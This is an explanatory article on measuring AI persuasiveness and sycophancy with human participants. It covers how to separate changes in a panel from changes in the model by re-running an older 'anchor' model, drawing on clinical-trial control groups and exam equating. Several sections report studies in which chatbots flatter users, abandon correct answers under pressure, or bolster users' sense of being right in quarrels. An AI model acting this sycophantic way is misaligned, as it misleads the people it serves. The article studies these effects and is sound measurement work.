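# Re-testing older AI models on current human panels to separate panel change from model change

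## Why can an AI model's score with human participants change when the model has not?

Some properties of an AI model show only in its effect on people. Persuasiveness is how much a conversation with the model changes what a person thinks or does. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and spare their feelings when independent judgment would serve them better. To measure either one, researchers recruit participants, have them talk with a model or read its answers, and record how they respond. The score depends on both the model and the participants, so it can change when only the participants do.

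In a hypothetical example, a research group found last year that a language model moved participants' opinions by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This year the group tests the model's successor and finds a shift of 9 points. The new model may be less persuasive than the old one, or it may be at least as persuasive but tested on people who are harder to persuade.

A group's panel is the set of participants it tests its models on, either the same people each time or new people recruited by the same rules. A wave is one round of testing on the panel. Panel drift is a change between waves in how the panel responds to an unchanged model.

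Chance could also produce a gap of one point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 132 ordinary people could shift strangers' political views in text chats. About 1,100 conversations gave an estimate of 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. At that precision, the research group could not tell a score of 10 from a score of 9. It would need roughly four times as many conversations to distinguish a one-point gap from chance. Suppose the group has run that many and the gap remains.

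### How researchers score persuasion

The simplest way to measure how much a conversation persuades people is to ask for their opinion before and after it. But answers also change for other reasons, because people reconsider once they have been asked or pick a slightly different point on the scale. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, and subtract that group's final average from the treated group's. Suppose the treated group's average rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The treated group changed by 12 points, but the effect of the conversation is 62 − 52 = 10 points.

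Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, scored 19 models in this way on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The treated group then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the same statements again. The effect was the treated group's average final rating minus the control group's, adjusted for each person's starting opinion. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so the score depends on when opinions are measured again.

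A persuasion score is measured against a control group, so changing what that group does can also raise or lower the score, even if the model stays the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control group chat with a model about a neutral topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a non-political video or a blank page. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants served as the control group and chatted with a model about travel, because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots and talking to one might itself change people's views of them.

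Studies can measure actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signing and donations alongside attitudes, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted real money given to a children's charity.

### How researchers score sycophancy

Many tests of sycophancy need no human participants, because software can count how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Among studies that do use participants, the tasks vary considerably.

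Some studies ask people to rate chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot. Statistical analysis narrowed the statements to eight, including that the chatbot "showed excessive flattery" and, scored in reverse, that it disagreed with the user's points. Chatbots instructed to flatter scored higher than chatbots instructed to challenge. These raters only read the conversations, though, and people who are talking to a chatbot themselves may miss its sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), users gave similarly high ratings for helpfulness and reliability to a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and largely failed to notice the difference.

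Another approach is to let people choose between chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had no preference.

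The remaining approach measures the chatbot's effect on the user's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On scales from 1 to 7, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured choices instead of ratings. Their 1,500 participants faced tasks such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They stated which way they were leaning and then decided, with or without chatting to a chatbot first. If sycophancy distorts decisions, the chat should push people further toward their first leaning.

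The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the user's leaning, but talking to the chatbot moved people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. A model can therefore write sycophantic text and still have a harmless or even useful effect on people's decisions.

The studies also seem to disagree on whether people like sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic version of a model less useful and less enjoyable, whereas most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred sycophancy. This is probably because the studies used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann increased the sycophancy of an ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with neutrality and challenge. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found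 both patterns in one study. Their participants found a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but rated two deliberately sycophantic versions no better than the default. Approval seems to rise with sycophancy up to about the level of current models and then stop rising. Sycophancy scores from two waves are therefore comparable only if both waves used the same kind of measure.

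### What can change between two waves

A model can change while its name stays the same. Providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say will not change, and aliases, which are names that they can point to a different version. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's promise from 2023 that for each pinned version "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". The promise did not cover aliases. In late 2023, the alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from June and was due to switch to a newer one on 11 December, according to a model table reproduced in another post, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). A researcher who used the alias in early December and again at Christmas would have tested two different models. Results can differ substantially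 between versions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 and found effects of 8.62 and 11.76 points, respectively.

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its answers can change with its serving settings, which include the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), the randomness of the sampling, the reasoning effort, and any tools and filters. Naveed and Fain ran GPT-5.4-mini under different system prompts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% under the prompt that put accuracy first, 59.6% with no such prompt, and 8.7% under the prompt that called for the most agreement. Settings also affect how persuasive a model is. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, models told to argue from facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with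 8.34 for models simply told to be persuasive. When the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points. Both gaps are more than twice the size of the one in the puzzle.

A panel's members can also change from one wave to the next, even when the recruiting rules stay the same, and a returning panel loses people. *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) uses the term attrition bias for the error that arises when those who drop out differ from those who stay in some way that matters to the result. In persuasion studies, people's initial views matter. Across the conditions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among participants who had initially disagreed with the position. Suppose that a model moves opponents by 15 points and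 everybody else by 5. Its score is 10 on a panel with 50% opponents and 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9 on a panel with 40%, although neither the model nor the way any given person responds to it has changed.

Taking part in earlier waves can also alter how the same panel members answer later ones, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies* warns that nobody can tell such artificial changes from real ones. How much this matters is disputed. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little sign of it in the centre's own national panel. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared 981 experienced respondents with 2,809 new ones and found it only in questions of knowledge, not attitude. That is reassuring for opinion scales, but perhaps less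 so for AI experiments, whose participants spend several minutes with a machine that gives them many facts, some of which they may still remember at the next wave.

Practice with AI outside the study could affect scores more than practice with the questionnaire. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after the chat than others did. If the share of such people in a panel grows between years, the same chatbot will get a different score. Participants' responses can also shift within weeks. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt slightly more understood by their chatbot as the sessions went by, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

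Comparing treated with untreated participants only partly corrects for outside events. If a news story raises support for a policy by 10 points in both groups, subtracting the untreated group's support from the treated group's removes that rise. But the story also leaves less room for persuasion. A participant already at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 5 points, so a story that makes a policy popular may lower every later persuasion score on it.

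Finally, researchers change their questions and interfaces, often for good reasons. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' first 2026 experiment, AI scored about 13 points above the control group, higher than any unmodified model in the 2025 work. But the 2026 experiment used ten policy positions that champion debaters had picked as the ones they could argue best, and it gave the models only the prompting strategy that had worked best in 2025. Either change could also raise an old model's score, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that the models improved.

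### Absolute and relative measures

A change in the participants can affect some scores more than others. An absolute measure places one model's answer or effect on a scale, such as a rating out of 5 or a shift of 10 points. A relative measure records which of two answers participants judge better.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, collects relative and absolute judgments in the same vote. A visitor can choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the vote with a simple mathematical model. Let *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ be the quality of the two answers as the visitor perceives it, and *r* the minimum quality the visitor will accept. The visitor votes "both are bad" if both *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are below *r*, and otherwise prefers the better answer.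 If the qualities are 6 and 4 and the threshold is 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the visitor votes "both are bad", although the first answer is still better than the second by the same amount.

An absolute verdict depends directly on the standard *r*, but a comparison of *q*ₐ with *q*ᵦ does not. Psychologists have therefore long expected comparisons to be steadier, and Chen and colleagues' votes on unchanged models support this for 2024. A higher standard can still affect comparisons by turning some contests into "both are bad". If those contests were unusual, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins can shift.

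Relative measures also have limits. A preference for one answer does not show that either answer was good, and it depends on the alternatives. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot, for example, chose it over two particular rivals. Participants cannot compare two models' persuasiveness in this way, because someone already persuaded by one model cannot come fresh to another on the same issue. Researchers measure shifts in points instead. A control group lets them compare a model's effect with no persuasion, but not with another model's effect, so the 10 and the 9 are both absolute scores. Comparing them assumes that a point was equally hard to win in both years.

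## How does running an old model beside a new one separate the two changes?

In the puzzle, last year's model, A, had an average effect of 10 in wave 1, written m(A,1) = 10. This year's model, B, had an average effect of 9 in wave 2, written m(B,2) = 9. These scores differ in both model and wave, so the research group needs a third score, m(A,2), to separate the two changes. It can get this score by running A again alongside B in wave 2. A is then an anchor model, an older model that researchers run again in later waves to link scores from different waves.

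Adding and subtracting m(A,2) splits the total change into two parts:

m(B,2) − m(A,1) = [m(B,2) − m(A,2)] + [m(A,2) − m(A,1)]

The left bracket holds the model difference, which is the gap between two models' scores on the same panel in the same wave. The right bracket holds the panel drift, as measured with A. Suppose that A scores 7 in wave 2. Then:

9 − 10 = (9 − 7) + (7 − 10)

−1 = 2 − 3

B is 2 points more persuasive than A on today's panel, and A is 3 points less persuasive than it was on last year's. The apparent 1-point loss therefore combines a 2-point gain from the new model with a 3-point drop from the change in panel. If A had scored 10 again, the whole loss would have come from the model, and if it had scored 9, from the panel.

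| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| New model B | not tested | 9 | unknown |
| B minus A | unknown | 2 | |

The equation holds for any three numbers, so it can't by itself show that the panel changed or that B would also have beaten A a year ago. Those conclusions need assumptions, and some need more than others.

### What each conclusion assumes

The 2-point gap on today's panel depends only on data from wave 2. The group assigns each participant at random to A, B or a control condition, so the three sets of participants differ only by chance before the conversations start. Last year's news and this year's recruitment affect all three alike. Even if the provider altered A during the year, B still beats the current version of A by 2 points.

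The control group's average also doesn't affect the gap between the two models, because it is subtracted from both. Suppose that in wave 2 the control group's final ratings average 52, A's participants average 59 and B's average 61. The effects are 59 − 52 = 7 and 61 − 52 = 9, and the gap between them is 2, the same as 61 − 59.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. The researchers also have to test both models on the same issues, with the same questions and on the same days, and hide which model is which, since participants may expect more from a model they know is the newest. Dropout can also bias the comparison. If the most stubborn participants abandon conversations with B but finish those with A, B's remaining participants will be easier to persuade and its score will be too high.

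The drift estimate of −3 assumes that A and the study's protocol stayed the same. If the panel had not changed but the provider had rewritten A's system prompt and made A 3 points less persuasive, the group would have recorded the same scores of 10, 7 and 9. The panel drift would then be zero, and B would be 1 point less persuasive than last year's A. The group could not tell this case from the original one by the scores alone. A new control task or a different set of issues would cause the same problem.

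Even if A and the protocol are fixed, the −3 combines the effects of new members, more practice with AI and every other change in the panel. The anchor therefore measures the size of the drift but not its cause.

The group might also want to estimate how B would have scored on last year's panel. Removing the drift from B's score gives 9 + 3 = 12, and adding the model difference to A's old score also gives 10 + 2 = 12. Nobody can check this estimate, because B did not exist in wave 1. It assumes parallel drift, meaning that the change in the panel shifts both models' scores by the same amount on the scale used. Chen and colleagues found roughly this kind of drift on Chatbot Arena, where votes for the other unchanged models accounted for most of the drift in each unchanged model's own votes. But a panel can also shift towards one model more than another.

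Whether drift is parallel depends on the scale used. If it is parallel in points, B would have scored 12, because A lost 3. If it is parallel in proportions, B would have scored 9 / 0.7 ≈ 12.9, because A kept 70% of its effect. Drift can be parallel on both scales only if the two models have the same effect or there is no drift.

A group that wants to know whether a new release is more persuasive than its predecessor needs only the gap of 2. But suppose a developer decided last year to add safeguards to any model scoring above 11. B scores 9 today but 12 on last year's scale. If the developer chose 11 because of the effect on real people, the relevant score is 9, because B will talk to today's people. The relevant score is 12 if the developer chose 11 as a measure of how capable a model had become, and the decision then depends on parallel drift.

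### Concurrent and historical controls in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same choice between a present comparison group and a past one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines a concurrent control group as one from the same population as the patients on the new drug, in the same trial and over the same period. A historical control group consists of patients treated earlier. The research group uses a historical control when it compares B's 9 with A's 10, and a concurrent control when it compares B's 9 with A's 7.

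According to the guide, researchers should use historical controls only where the treatment's effect is dramatic, the disease takes a predictable course and the outcome is objective. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, give the extreme case of a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Tests of persuasion are far from meeting these conditions because the gaps between models are often a few points, opinions shift with events, and the usual outcome is a person's own rating of how much they agree.

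*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, a review of 48 randomised comparisons in childhood cancer, gives an idea of how large the error can be. Control groups did better than the trial planners had expected in 73% of the comparisons, and by 3.8% on average over all 48. A new drug tested against the expected figure would have looked better than it was. Some control groups did over 10% better or worse than expected, so adding 3.8% to every expected figure would not have fixed the problem. In the puzzle, the bias runs the other way because the panel became harder to persuade, so comparing the new model with last year's score makes it look worse than it is.

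A concurrent comparison can still be unfair. In its guide, the FDA warns against giving the older drug at too low a dose, which here would be like running A with low reasoning effort and B with high. It also warns that a trial favours the new drug if many of the patients have already failed to respond to the older one. A returning panel could have the same problem if it consists largely of people whom A failed to persuade last year.

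The guide also gives a reason to keep the control group, even though its score cancels out when A and B are compared. If A and B had scored the same in wave 2, they might have been equally persuasive, or the study might have been unable to tell them apart, perhaps because nearly everyone on the panel already agreed with the positions the models argued for. FDA uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one, and recommends checking it with a three-arm trial that compares a new drug, a known drug and a placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. Similarly, A's score of 7 against the control group shows that this panel was still open to persuasion. A good past record cannot replace this check. The guide lists conditions, including depression and anxiety, in which drugs that are known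 to work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

### How many participants the comparison takes

Suppose that participants' final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that each arm, meaning each group assigned to one model or to no persuasion, has 1,000 people. The average of one arm then has a standard error of 25 / √1,000 ≈ 0.8. The model difference involves two averages, A's and B's in wave 2, so its standard error is:

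25 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.1

The panel drift involves four averages, because each wave has its own control group. If the group recruits new people for each wave, the standard error is:

25 × √(4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6

B's projected score of 12 on last year's panel also depends on four averages and has the same standard error. That error does not account for the chance that the parallel-drift assumption is false. Drift is easier to track for a sycophancy rating that needs no control group, because it involves only A's two averages and is therefore as precise as the model difference.

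With 1,000 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the model difference of 2 runs from −0.2 to 4.2, and the interval for the drift of −3 runs from −6.1 to 0.1. Both include zero, so the group could not yet rule out chance as the explanation for either change. If the true model difference is 2 points, a study of this size has only about a 43% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, the number of people needed in each arm is:

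2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 2-point drift takes about 4,900 people per arm in each wave, twice as many as detecting a 2-point model difference, because four averages contribute error instead of two. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a 1-point model difference takes about 9,800 per arm.

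Adjusting for participants' starting opinions can considerably reduce the number of participants needed. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the starting ratings explain 64% of the variance in the final ones. The adjustment then lowers the standard deviation from 25 points to 25 × √0.36 = 15, and detecting a 2-point difference between models takes about 880 people per arm instead of 2,450.

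The errors in the two results are also linked, because A's wave 2 average appears in both with opposite signs. If A draws unusually stubborn participants and scores 1 point too low, the model difference comes out 1 point too high and the drift 1 point too negative. In the puzzle, the true values might then be a gain of 1 and a drift of −2. Peto and Pike recommended looking at earlier results for this reason. They argued that if a trial's control patients did much worse than similar earlier patients, a significant benefit from the new treatment is probably a chance finding. With a single anchor model, the group can't easily tell an unlucky draw from real drift. A second old model would help, since two independent arms are unlikely to both draw such stubborn participants.

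### What returning participants add

Some people give high ratings in every wave and others low ones. When the same people return, these lasting differences cancel out of the change between waves. If a person's final ratings in the two waves have a correlation of r, the standard error of the drift becomes:

25 × √(4 × (1 − r) / 1,000)

The standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.1 with r = 0.5, and to 0.8 with r = 0.75. Dropout reduces this benefit. If only 700 of each 1,000 people return, the standard error with r = 0.5 is 1.3.

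The gain depends on people staying in the same arm. If the group randomly reassigned everyone to A or the control group in wave 2, a person with high ratings would be as likely to raise one average as the other, and a simple comparison of averages would gain nothing. But B also needs participants, and if the group kept all returning participants with A and gave B only newcomers, the measured difference between the models would also reflect the participants' difference in experience.

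One solution is to assign 2,000 people to A in wave 1 and split them at random between A and B in wave 2. Both groups then start wave 2 having used A once, and the group that uses A again provides the estimate of drift. The groups may still differ in carryover, the effect of a participant's earlier session on a later one. People who use A again may see arguments they already know, while those who switch to B may see new ones.

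A returning panel shows how the same people changed, but not any change in who joins the panel. A group that normally recruits new people for each wave needs a measure of drift that includes both.

### How to divide a fixed budget

If the group only wants to measure the difference between the models, it should split its wave 2 conversations equally between A and B. With 2,000 conversations, an equal split gives that difference a standard error of 1.12. The standard error rises to 1.29 with 500 conversations for A and 1,500 for B, and to 1.69 with 250 for A and 1,750 for B. A group that wants more data on B, its new model, can therefore cut A's share to a quarter with a modest loss of precision, but not much further.

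The best split of participants changes when researchers also want to measure drift, because both results use A's average, while only one uses B's and only the other uses the control group's. Minimising the sum of the two squared standard errors gives a ratio of √2 : 1 : 1 for A, B and the control group, or about 1,240, 880 and 880 out of 3,000 participants. This lowers the standard error of the model difference only slightly, from 1.12 with equal groups to 1.10.

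Sharing one anchor among several new models saves much more. Suppose the group has 4,000 conversations, not counting the control group, and three new models to compare with A. If each new model had its own group for A, there would be six arms of about 667 people, and each new model's difference from A would have a standard error of 1.37. With one shared group for A and four equal arms of 1,000, the standard error is 1.12. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2023), a draft guide, gives √3 : 1 : 1 : 1 as an example allocation for a control arm shared by three drugs. With A as the control, that puts about 1,460 people in A's group and 845 in each new model's, and lowers the standard error to 1.08. But comparisons among the new models become less precise, with a standard error of 1.22 instead of 1.12.

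Sharing one group for A has a drawback. If that group makes A look worse than it is by chance, all three new models will look better than they are. A larger group for A reduces this risk, as FDA notes for control groups shared by several drugs.

A large wave 2 cannot make up for a small wave 1. If last year's arms had 1,000 people each, the standard error of the drift between two fresh samples cannot fall below 1.1, however many people the group recruits now. A group that expects to re-test a model in later years should therefore use a large sample in the first test.

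If the group changes the split partway through a wave, it should also adjust for the change. Suppose it assigns 500 people to each model in the first month, then 200 to A and 800 to B in the second, and the panel becomes 3 points harder for both models to persuade in the second month. Pooling the months lowers A's average by 3 × 200/700 ≈ 0.9 and B's by 3 × 800/1,300 ≈ 1.8, which creates a false gap of about 1 point. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes this bias in drug trials, along with analyses that adjust for each period in which the allocation stayed constant. Here the group could calculate the gap within each month and average the two.

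### Can last year's conversations replace this year's?

The group could save money by reusing its 1,000 conversations with A from wave 1. Statisticians have studied this option in platform trials, which test several drugs against a shared control group and let drugs enter and leave over time. For a drug that enters late, the trial has concurrent controls, who joined while the drug was available, and non-concurrent controls, who joined earlier.

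*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021) analyses a trial with two periods. A control group and one treatment run in both periods, and a second treatment joins in the second. The persuasion study has the same layout if A is the control, the group with no persuasive conversation is the first treatment, and B is the second treatment. The method adjusts the control group's first-period average by the change seen in the first treatment, then combines the result with the control group's second-period average. When all arms are the same size, the adjusted first-period average gets a weight of one quarter.

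Suppose that last year A's participants ended at 62 and the untreated group at 52, and that this year A's end at 59, the untreated group again at 52 and B's at 61. The blended average for A is:

¾ × 59 + ¼ × [62 + (52 − 52)] = 59.75

The estimated gap between B and A is now 61 − 59.75 = 1.25 points instead of 2, while the standard error has fallen only from 1.12 to 1.05. The estimate moved because the method assumes that A's effect was the same in both years, meaning that A's participants and the untreated group changed by the same amount. But A's effect fell by 3 points, which is the change that re-testing A was meant to detect.

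Bofill Roig and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased when trends over time are equal in all arms and add to the treatment effects on the statistical model's scale. In their simulations, when trends differed between arms, some tests with yes-or-no outcomes detected a benefit that didn't exist more than 10% of the time, against a target of 2.5%. They name shifting patient populations and ceilings on the outcome scale as possible causes, and both can occur on a persuasion panel. A version that allows the first treatment to have its own trend kept false findings under control, but the old control data no longer contributed to the estimated effect.

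*Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2024) similarly found that non-concurrent controls do not improve precision in large samples when researchers adjust for the time of entry with doubly robust estimators, which remain valid if either of two statistical models is correct. The extra precision in Bofill Roig and colleagues' method thus comes from assuming equal trends, and a group unwilling to assume them gains little from its old data.

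Bofill Roig and colleagues still see a case for old controls in small trials, where the reduction in random error may outweigh some bias. In the example, blending reduces the average squared error of the model difference if the true drift in A's effect was less than about 1.6 points. The standard error of the drift is also 1.6 points, so the group cannot tell whether the true drift was below that threshold. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) reviews Bayesian methods that give old data less weight the more they differ from new data. These methods guard against large drifts, but they have to estimate the difference from the same noisy averages.

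FDA's revised draft, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), recommends that platform trials generally use only concurrent controls for their main comparisons. Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, is more open to old data. Treating old controls as historical data usually requires the outcome itself to have stayed stable, while modelling the change over time requires only that differences between arms stayed constant, which he thinks is more often true. Comparing B's 9 directly with last year's 10 therefore assumes a stable outcome, whereas projecting B's score of 12 assumes only a constant difference between A and B. Viele would still use old data only as a supplement and would almost never shrink the current control group because of them. On that advice, the research group would give A a full-sized arm in wave 2 and use last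 year's conversations to measure the drift.

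## What does test equating teach about using old models as anchors?

Exam boards have long faced a similar problem. They write new questions for each sitting so that nobody benefits from having seen the old ones, but then they have to compare students who answered different questions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The students may be better, the questions may be easier, or both. Equating adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test, so that a score means the same whichever version a student took. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the SAT, a US college admissions test, used questions shared between versions for this purpose in 1941.

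### How shared questions separate students from questions

In the common-item design for non-equivalent groups, two groups of students who may differ in ability take different versions of a test that share some questions. If the shared questions work the same way for both groups, a difference in scores on them reflects a difference in ability. Any remaining difference between the groups' average scores on the full test reflects how difficult the versions are.

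In an example from Kolen, last year's students average 72 on the old version of a 100-question test, and this year's average 77 on the new version. The two versions share 20 questions. Last year's students get 13 of these right on average (65%), and this year's get 15 (75%). This year's students are 10 percentage points better on the shared questions but only 5 points better on the whole test. On the simplest reading, they would have scored 82 on the old version, so the new version is 5 points harder.

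Exam boards use more careful methods. One of them, chained linear equating, first uses this year's students to convert a score on the new version into a score on the shared questions. It then uses last year's students to convert that into a score on the old version. Each step matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages. Let m be an average and σ a standard deviation, let N, O and S stand for the new version, the old version and the shared questions, and let 1 and 2 stand for last year and this year. A score x on the new version becomes s on the shared questions and then y on the old version:

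s = m(S,2) + [σ(S,2) / σ(N,2)] × [x − m(N,2)]

y = m(O,1) + [σ(O,1) / σ(S,1)] × [s − m(S,1)]

Suppose that the standard deviation is 2.5 on the shared questions in both years, 10 on the old version and 12 on the new one. For a student who scores 77 on the new version:

s = 15 + (2.5 / 12) × (77 − 77) = 15

y = 72 + (10 / 2.5) × (15 − 13) = 80

A 77 on the new version is equivalent to an 80 on the old one, so the new version is 3 points harder for the average student. The adjustment shrinks as scores rise, so a 65 becomes a 70 but an 89 becomes a 90.

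The Tucker method instead estimates how well scores on the shared questions predict scores on the rest of the test. Kolen supposes that this method puts this year's students 4 points ahead of last year's, compared with 8 points under the chained method. This year's students would then have averaged 76 on the old version, which makes the new version 1 point easier. With the standard deviations above, a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the shared questions and scores on the old version would produce this result, because the Tucker method in effect multiplies the 8 points by the correlation.

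The same averages can thus lead to estimates that the new version is 5 points harder, 3 points harder or 1 point easier. Moses reports that the chained method and the family that includes Tucker's agree if the correlation is perfect or if both groups do equally well on the shared questions. Otherwise, the chained method tends to have less error when the groups differ a lot, and the Tucker family tends to have less when they differ little. An exam board needs shared questions that predict whole-test scores well if it wants its results to depend less on the choice of method.

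### Models in place of questions

The parts of an exam correspond to those of a persuasion study as follows.

| Exam | Persuasion study |
|---|---|
| Students in one year | Panel in one wave |
| Question | Model |
| Shared questions | Anchor model |
| Students' ability | How easily the panel changes its mind |
| Difficulty of the questions | Persuasiveness of the models |

However, an exam board has to remove the effect of the questions to measure the students, while a group that tests AI models has to remove the effect of the people on its panel to measure the models.

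The research group's estimate that B would have scored 12 on last year's panel (9 − 7 + 10 = 12) uses mean equating, the simplest method, which shifts every score by the same amount. Linear equating can also stretch or shrink the scale, and an exam board estimates by how much from the spread of students' scores. The research group can't estimate this from the spread of participants' final opinions, because people differ mainly in what they thought before the conversation.

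A second old model could show whether the scale has stretched. Suppose that an old model C scored 6 in wave 1 and 4 in wave 2. The gap between A and C has shrunk from 4 points to 3, so each point in wave 2 corresponds to 4/3 of a point in wave 1. B's estimated score on last year's panel is then:

10 + (4/3) × (9 − 7) ≈ 12.7

With 1,000 people per arm, each gap between A and C has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the ratio of 4/3 is very uncertain. The group would need much larger samples, or many more old models, to justify choosing 12.7 over 12.

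### What makes a good anchor

Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the questions on the test. A long anchor matters because individual questions can become easier or harder independently of the others, and one such question among 20 has little effect. Kolen notes that in medical licensing exams, new knowledge can even change which answer is correct.

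A single old model has no such protection. Suppose the drift in people's responses varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. An anchor of 20 models would typically miss the average drift by 3 / √20 ≈ 0.7 points, and an anchor of one model by 3. Recruiting more participants would not reduce this error. Moses explains that standard errors of equating usually treat the questions as fixed. The research group's standard error of 1.6 for its drift estimate treats A as fixed in the same way, so it leaves this error out. If the group wanted to generalise from A to other models, the standard error would be √(1.6² + 3²) = 3.4. The 2-point gap between A and B on today's panel does not depend on this generalisation.

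Testing A on many political issues only partly helps. Ten issues give the group ten shared tasks, and news about one issue will not distort the scores on the other nine. But A argues all ten in the same style, so if people tire of that style, all ten scores will fall together.

The shared questions should also be a "mini version" of the whole test, in Kolen's words. He imagines a test with equal numbers of two types of question. One group answers 70% of the first type and 80% of the second correctly, and the other group does the reverse, so both average 75%. If three quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them. The exam board would wrongly conclude that the groups differ in ability by 5 points.

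Something similar could happen if A and B persuade people in different ways. Suppose that between the waves, statistics become 2 points more persuasive to the panel and personal stories become 2 points less persuasive. If A mostly cites statistics and B mostly tells stories, A's score rises while B's would have fallen. An anchor model should therefore argue like the new model, so a recent release from the same developer is a better choice than a famous but very old one.

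Anchors resemble current tests and models less as they age. In a memo on trend reporting in US education, Ho explains that researchers must keep a measure constant to measure change, but a constant measure covers less and less of what students currently learn. An old model's information also stops at some date, so its arguments about a tax that the government has since abolished are outdated in much the same way as the medical question whose correct answer has changed.

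Finally, the shared questions should come at about the same point in both versions, because a question's position often affects its difficulty. If they form a separate section that doesn't count towards the result, the exam board has to disguise that section so that students try equally hard on it. A single old model can meet these conditions as well as 20 could, as long as the set-up stays the same and the model is unlabelled.

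### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of US students, ran into serious trouble when it reused questions unchanged but altered their context. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes 1986 reading results that appeared to show a large fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that NAEP had apparently never seen such an abnormal result in its 18 years and delayed publication by at least four months.

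Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of experts blamed a decline in NAEP scores on changes in the test's design and administration. The majority thought these changes might have hurt weaker students most. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real.

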